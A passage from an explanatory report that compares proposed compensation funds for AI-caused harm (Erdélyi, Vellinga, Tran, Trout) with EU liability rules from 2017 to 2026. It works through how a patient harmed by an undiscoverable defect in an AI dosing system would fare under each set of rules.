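The fund would also have to decide which claims qualify. If it paid only when no one was liable, its staff would have to work out what the firm could have foreseen, the kind of legal inquiry that makes lawsuits slow and expensive. The Erdélyis object that no-fault schemes lose much of their advantage when they investigate how an injury happened. If the fund skipped the inquiry, it would pay many people who could have won in court and become a general accident fund.

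The Erdélyis have a partial answer, because their schemes would also accept claims that are too expensive to pursue in court. Such claims are fairly easy to identify, since a lawsuit costing €50,000 is not worth bringing over a loss of €20,000. But a cost test would favour small claims, and the Erdélyis want to pay only for substantial losses.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi became more cautious about the risk that a fund would run out of money. In 2020, they called crises large enough to empty a fund and require state help "unlikely in the AI context". In 2021, they called such crises "a highly remote possibility", but added that this could change because nobody can predict the course of AI innovation. They still thought firms were unlikely to have to make extra payments after an accident.

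Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that companies in healthcare, finance and logistics often build on the same AI models, so one error can spread through all of these industries. The Erdélyis' separate schemes could then face a surge of claims at once. Financial guarantee schemes can turn to the state in a crisis, but an AI fund financed only by industry would have to delay payments, reduce them or raise contributions.

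### Injuries, supervised trials and harm across borders

In 2024, the legal scholar Nynke Vellinga proposed a European fund that would pay compensation without deciding whether anyone was liable. It would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Claimants would have to link the harm to the system, but they would not have to prove that the system was defective, because that is difficult and would delay payment.

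The system's provider, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, would contribute to Vellinga's fund. If the provider was based outside the EU, the distributor would pay instead. One person could decide simple claims using a list of injuries, and a panel of three would decide harder ones. Vellinga also suggests letting the fund recover its money through tort law, which would preserve some of the deterrence lost in the Erdélyis' design.

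Vellinga's fund would be easier to run than the Erdélyis', but it would leave property damage and purely financial loss to the courts. The rejected loan applicants in the Erdélyis' example would get nothing from it. Vellinga acknowledges that the fund might weaken efforts to prevent harm, and wants economists to study its incentives. The article draws on the oil pollution fund, nuclear liability treaties, New Zealand's accident scheme and funds for victims of crime and terrorism, but does not cite the Erdélyis.

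In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Ha-Chi Tran (2025) proposes that the state compensate people harmed by AI, but only in trials in regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a regulator supervises selected firms as they test new products and temporarily relaxes some of the rules. People harmed in these trials would not have to prove fault or a defect. Tran models the scheme on programmes that compensate people injured by vaccines. Tran argues that a state that designs and supervises a trial helps create the risk and should share responsibility for it. The scheme would also help small firms in poorer countries that could not afford large claims.

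This is a stronger argument for public money than a general wish to promote AI, and the state would at least know which firms were taking part. But firms might be less careful if the state paid for their mistakes, so the scheme would depend heavily on how well the regulator supervised them. Tran leaves open whether the scheme should replace lawsuits or supplement them, and how much the state could afford.

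Harm that crosses borders is harder to deal with. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. A national guarantee scheme could charge the local company but might struggle to collect from the developer. The Erdélyis hope for an international system eventually, but admit the prospect is remote.

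Tran examines earlier ways of sharing international risks without proposing a particular fund. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, private insurance covers at least the first €700 million, the country concerned provides at least €500 million more, and the member states together add at least €300 million. The convention makes the nuclear plant's operator liable regardless of fault. AI has no equally obvious party to hold liable, since a small company may operate a system that a much richer one developed. Rivalry between the United States and China would make any treaty harder to agree on.

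Tran also objects to using public money for AI harm in general, because AI companies would keep their profits while taxpayers covered their losses, and might become less careful. Tran makes an exception where governments are closely involved in creating the risk, as in a sandbox. Neither the 2026 paper nor *Bridging Liability Gaps* cites the Erdélyis, but this objection supports their preference for industry money. The drawback of that preference is that nobody would cover the fund's shortfall in a disaster. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, tries to solve this with three layers. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the American government would reinsure the most extreme ones.

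### Catastrophes and mutual insurance

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout starts from the disasters that the Erdélyis thought remote. A company cannot pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Trout proposes that the American government cover these losses and require developers to pay for the coverage through a fee on each training run above a certain amount of computing power.

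To set the fee, the government would regularly ask experts how likely particular disasters were. It would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which favours answers that are more common than the experts as a group predicted. If 30% of experts give an answer and the group expected only 15% to give it, that answer scores well. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do so. The experts would include developers, who know their own systems but would want to understate the danger. Trout therefore suggests ignoring each developer's estimate when calculating that developer's fee, and making sure that most of the experts are independent.

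Trout's survey method would provide a way to set a price without a history of accidents, and the Erdélyis' design lacks one. The method would still depend on the government asking about the right disasters, and Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. In the usual formula for this method, known as quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Four developers giving $1 million each would produce $16 million for a project, while one developer giving $4 million would produce $4 million.

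Trout does not cite the Erdélyis, and the two proposals differ on the law as well as on funding. Trout wants developers to be strictly liable for these catastrophes, while the Erdélyis reject blanket strict liability for AI. Trout recognises that no government could compensate the victims of human extinction, so for that risk the fee would work only as a tax that encourages care.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described another approach, in which leading AI developers would share liability for losses that one of them could not pay. Each firm would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals and cooperate with them on safety. The firms might also set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

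Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani proposed such an insurer in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published in Lawfare in September 2026. It would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Trout had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company by the time the piece was published, so he had a professional interest in insurance as a solution.

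Mutual insurance has worked well for other dangers. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick and improved the city's firefighting equipment. Shipowners' mutuals have existed for about 170 years and now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But a mutual for the most advanced AI developers would have only a few members, and a single accident could cost more than they could pay together.

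The mutual might set premiums better than a public agency because its members know each other's systems. However, a liability insurer normally pays only what its customers legally owe. Unless the law also changed, the mutual would not help the victims at the center of the Erdélyis' proposal, who suffer harm for which no one is liable.

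## European Union liability rules compared with the fund, 2017 to 2026

Erdélyi and Erdélyi do not compare their fund in detail with the European Union's plans, although EU institutions were working on the same problem at the time. The EU first proposed making companies pay for unforeseeable harm and insure against it. The law that eventually passed is more favorable to producers, but it includes a short provision on compensation schemes that is similar to the Erdélyis' proposal.

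### Strict liability and insurance, 2017 to 2020

In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Such resolutions have no legal force, but they put pressure on the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. Members reasoned that existing law works when somebody "could have foreseen and avoided" a robot's harmful behaviour. They expected robots that learn from their own experience to behave unforeseeably, and concluded that existing law would not be enough. The Erdélyis posted roughly the same argument almost three years later.

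Parliament asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which would focus on whoever could reduce the risk. Members also wanted compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund to pay for damage that no insurance covered.

Parliament also asked the Commission to study a broader fund. It could cover all robots or a single category, and contributors could pay once, when a robot went on sale, or regularly throughout its life. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed might get limited liability in return. The Erdélyis would give firms less protection, since a victim who refuses their fund's offer can still sue. Parliament's request also covered only machines with at least a small physical body, so it would have excluded a bank's lending program.

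In November 2019, the same month as the Erdélyis' preprint, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group convened by the Commission, published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. Its conclusions were nearly the opposite of the Erdélyis'. The group wanted strict liability for anyone who operates a technology that moves around in public and can cause significant harm, such as a delivery robot. It also wanted producers to pay for defects that nobody could have discovered.

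Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a producer is strictly liable for a defective product, but can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect (the development risk defence). The experts' headline finding was that this defence should not apply to emerging digital technologies, which would have changed the law. Their detailed explanation would remove the defence only where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur, as it nearly always is for a system that uses machine learning.

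This is a good reply to the Erdélyis. Like the tiger's owner, the company knows the general danger, and it can charge for that risk or decide not to sell.

The experts saw little need for new kinds of compensation fund if the liability rules worked properly. They wanted funds mainly for people who have a valid claim but cannot collect, for example because the machine that hit them was uninsured or cannot be identified. They also suggested that countries might compensate people seriously injured by hackers, as they do victims of violent crime. They warned that if no insurer will cover a new technology, making insurance compulsory could amount to a ban.

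The European Parliament then wrote its own draft law, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, and adopted it in October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The draft proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. A system would be high-risk if, acting autonomously, it had a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". The Erdélyis think unexpectedness rules out liability, but the draft made it one of the reasons for imposing liability. Operators could escape liability only in cases of force majeure, not by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted on its own.

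In exchange, Parliament capped what operators would owe at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other economic losses. Each cap covered a whole incident, however many people were harmed. If a delivery robot injured ten people who each lost €500,000, the operator would pay €2 million of the €5 million total, or €200,000 per person. Operators would have to carry insurance up to these limits.

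For all other AI systems, the court would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved that it had chosen, monitored and updated the system properly. A victim of unforeseeable harm would therefore usually get nothing from a careful operator. Parliament opposed an EU-level fund that used public money to fill gaps in insurance. But it encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for disasters that far exceeded the caps, and thought that funds could also cover harm from a system not yet on the high-risk list. This second use is quite close to the Erdélyis' idea, since a system that regulators have not yet recognised as dangerous is a likely source of unforeseen harm.

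### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022) covered only non-contractual claims based on fault and did not introduce strict liability for operators. Most businesses the Commission consulted thought strict liability disproportionate, national legal traditions differed, and the kinds of AI that might justify it were not yet widely available. The Commission planned to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance later.

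Article 3 covered the disclosure of evidence about AI systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. Suppose a rejected loan applicant suspected that a bank's high-risk system had discriminated against her. If her claim was plausible, a court could order the bank or its supplier to disclose relevant evidence, but no more than she needed. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

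Article 4 was about causation. The applicant would still have to prove that the bank was at fault, perhaps because it had failed to monitor the system, and that the system's decision caused her loss. But she would struggle to prove that the lack of monitoring led to the decision, so the court would presume this link if it was likely in the circumstances. The bank could again rebut the presumption. For a high-risk system, the presumption would not apply if the bank showed that she had enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. For other systems, it would apply only if the court found that the link was excessively difficult to prove.

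None of this would help if the bank had done everything the law required and could not have known about the flaw. The directive made fault and its consequences easier to prove but did not create liability without fault. In the Erdélyis' terms, it was aimed at claims that are too uncertain or costly to bring, not at harm that nobody could have foreseen.

The Commission had some evidence for the Erdélyis' worry about investment. In a 2020 survey of European companies, 43% of those that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the most commonly named one. The companies were referring to liability in general, so their answers do not show that unforeseeable harm was the problem or that any company gave up its plans.

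Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's approach "half-hearted". He was responding to this proposal and the revision of the Product Liability Directive published alongside it, not to the Erdélyis. He argued that product liability is less strict than it sounds, because a claimant who alleges a defective design generally has to show that the manufacturer fell short of some standard of conduct, which is much like proving fault. He also objected that the product liability proposal left out purely financial losses, even though many high-risk AI systems are used to hire people, score borrowers and price insurance. Errors in such systems are hard to prove because there is usually no "true" credit score to compare with the one the system produced.

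Hacker wanted truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should never cause harm, such as medical AI and self-driving cars. He wanted only rebuttable presumptions for systems that inevitably disappoint some people, such as credit scoring. He also proposed an EU-wide fund for defects that nobody could have discovered. It would pay people who could show that their claims would have been valid without the development risk defence.

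This entry test is clearer than the Erdélyis', though someone still has to establish that there was a defect. Hacker argued that the fund would not make producers careless, because by definition they could not have found the defect. That seems right for ordinary precautions but less convincing for research, since a producer that pays nothing for undiscoverable defects has little reason to develop tests that would find them.

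The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argued for strict liability for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many possible uses. Hacker would apply strict liability only where someone deploys such a model for a specific high-risk purpose. The institute's approach could do more for victims of unforeseeable harm, because the use that injures them may be one that nobody had identified as high-risk, but it would also make developers liable for uses they did not choose.

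The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and did so later that year. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* gives the official reason, "No foreseeable agreement", and reports that the Commission promised to assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. Shortly before the announcement, JD Vance, the American vice president, had criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Axel Voss, the centre-right member leading Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake".

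The withdrawal mattered little to victims of unforeseeable harm, because they would have had no fault to prove. It mattered more to people who have good claims against careless companies but cannot afford the experts to prove them.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The other 2022 proposal did pass. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that first go on the market, or into service, from 9 December 2026. Products launched earlier stay under the 1985 rules. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", which had left products launched on the 9th under neither directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law.

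Software now counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

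The directive helps claimants with proof in several ways:

- A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- Once there is a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
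- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. These rules therefore do not compensate the rejected loan applicant, as Hacker had complained.

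Against the experts' advice, lawmakers kept the development risk defence, but it is narrow, and the manufacturer has to prove it. Hacker points out that the EU's Court of Justice has long judged the state of knowledge objectively, so a manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. The knowledge must also concern the defect, not the injury. A company that sold the wolf and husky classifier could not use the defence, even if the accident that followed was surprising, because testing the classifier on a few huskies in snow would have exposed the defect.

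The defence is even narrower for software that the manufacturer can update, because the product remains within the manufacturer's control after it is sold. Hacker read the draft, which treated such products the same way, as making the manufacturer liable if the defect becomes discoverable during that period of control. Many AI companies update their systems for years.

The Commission's draft would have stopped member states from removing the defence for undiscoverable defects, but the final text lets them. They can keep existing laws that make producers liable for such defects if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of products, in the public interest and in proportion to the aim. A country must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion before it puts a new rule into effect. These provisions are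 hard to reconcile with the Erdélyis' claim that every kind of liability depends on foreseeability, because they expressly permit countries to hold producers liable for defects that were impossible to discover.

Article 8(5) is closer to their proposal. If victims of a defective product get no compensation because nobody can be held liable under the directive, or because those liable are insolvent or no longer exist, a member state may use an existing compensation scheme for that sector or create a new one, "preferably not funded by public revenue". The Erdélyis also want separate schemes for each sector and would prefer industry to pay. However, the provision is optional, leaves the design to each country, and doesn't set rules on what firms should contribute. It would not help people whose claims are merely too expensive to pursue, because in those cases someone can be held liable.

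Some countries have already gone further. In a draft of the directive, the Council of the European Union noted that they compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective, and it left them free to continue.

### A patient injured by an undiscoverable defect

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set radiation doses. The system gives one patient far too much radiation because of a defect that no test could have revealed at the time, and she can no longer work. The manufacturer and the hospital both took every reasonable precaution. The table shows how she would fare under each set of rules, leaving aside any claim under her contract with the hospital. It omits the 2017 resolution because Parliament had not yet chosen a rule.

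| Rules | Who pays | What the patient must prove | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2019 | The manufacturer | That the system harmed her and was defective, though a court could make the manufacturer disprove the defect | Injury and resulting losses |
| Parliament's draft, 2020, high-risk list | The hospital or its insurer | That the system caused the injury | Treatment, lost earnings and extra needs, up to €2 million |
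| Parliament's draft, 2020, other AI | No one, if the hospital proves it was careful | That the system caused the injury | None in this case |
| AI Liability Directive, 2022 | No one | Fault, which is absent here | None in this case |
| Product Liability Directive, 2024 | No one, if the manufacturer proves the defence | Defect, injury and causal link, with help from presumptions | None in this case |
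| The same, where a country has removed the defence | The manufacturer | Defect, injury and causal link, with help from presumptions | Injury and resulting financial loss, plus pain and suffering if national law allows |
| The Erdélyis' AI guarantee scheme | The fund | Her grounds for compensation, to a standard not yet decided | Substantial losses, including purely financial ones |

Under Parliament's draft, much would have depended on whether the dosing system was on the high-risk list, and it might well not have been. Members contrasted high-risk AI, which endangers random passers-by, with hospital surgery, where the people at risk are known in advance and have usually consented. The expert group had similar doubts about strict liability for the operators of surgical robots, but under its plan the patient could still have sought compensation from the manufacturer.

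Under the 2024 directive, the outcome of a claim can depend on when the injury happens. Suppose the system goes on sale in January 2027, researchers publish a test in June 2028 that would reveal the defect, and the manufacturer can still send out updates. The development risk defence would probably defeat a claim by a patient injured in 2027, but on Hacker's reading, a patient injured in the same way in 2029 should win.

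Removing the defence would help the earlier patient in much the same way as a fund, without requiring a new agency or advance estimates of each firm's risk. The company whose product injured her would pay. A fund would be more useful if that company had gone bankrupt. Vellinga's proposed fund would also pay her if the system was high-risk under the AI Act.

The Erdélyis' scheme has a bigger advantage when the loss is only financial. If an undiscoverable defect in an AI system wiped out someone's savings, the 2024 directive would not cover the loss, even in a country that had removed the defence for such defects.

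### The October 2026 debate

Parliament was nearly unanimous in 2020, but in a debate on AI on 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring liability rules back. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the 2022 directive "a big mistake" and wanted the Commission to propose it again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay.

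The comparison is a little unfair to existing law, because the Product Liability Directive was about to apply the same liability rules to software as to chargers. But van Sparrentak also wanted a liability act to cover the testing and development of AI. She had found a real gap there, since the directive applies only to products on the market or in service, and some of the 2026 agent incidents happened during tests.

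Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had also said the act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But the centre-right was not completely united. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counted Voss among the members who saw gaps in the law.

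The AI Act may well prevent some harm, but it does not compensate anyone. The Commission said in 2022 that safety requirements offer no individual relief to people whom AI has already injured. Reviving the directive would help some of them, but if it came back unchanged, the patient with the radiation injury would still have to prove that somebody was at fault.
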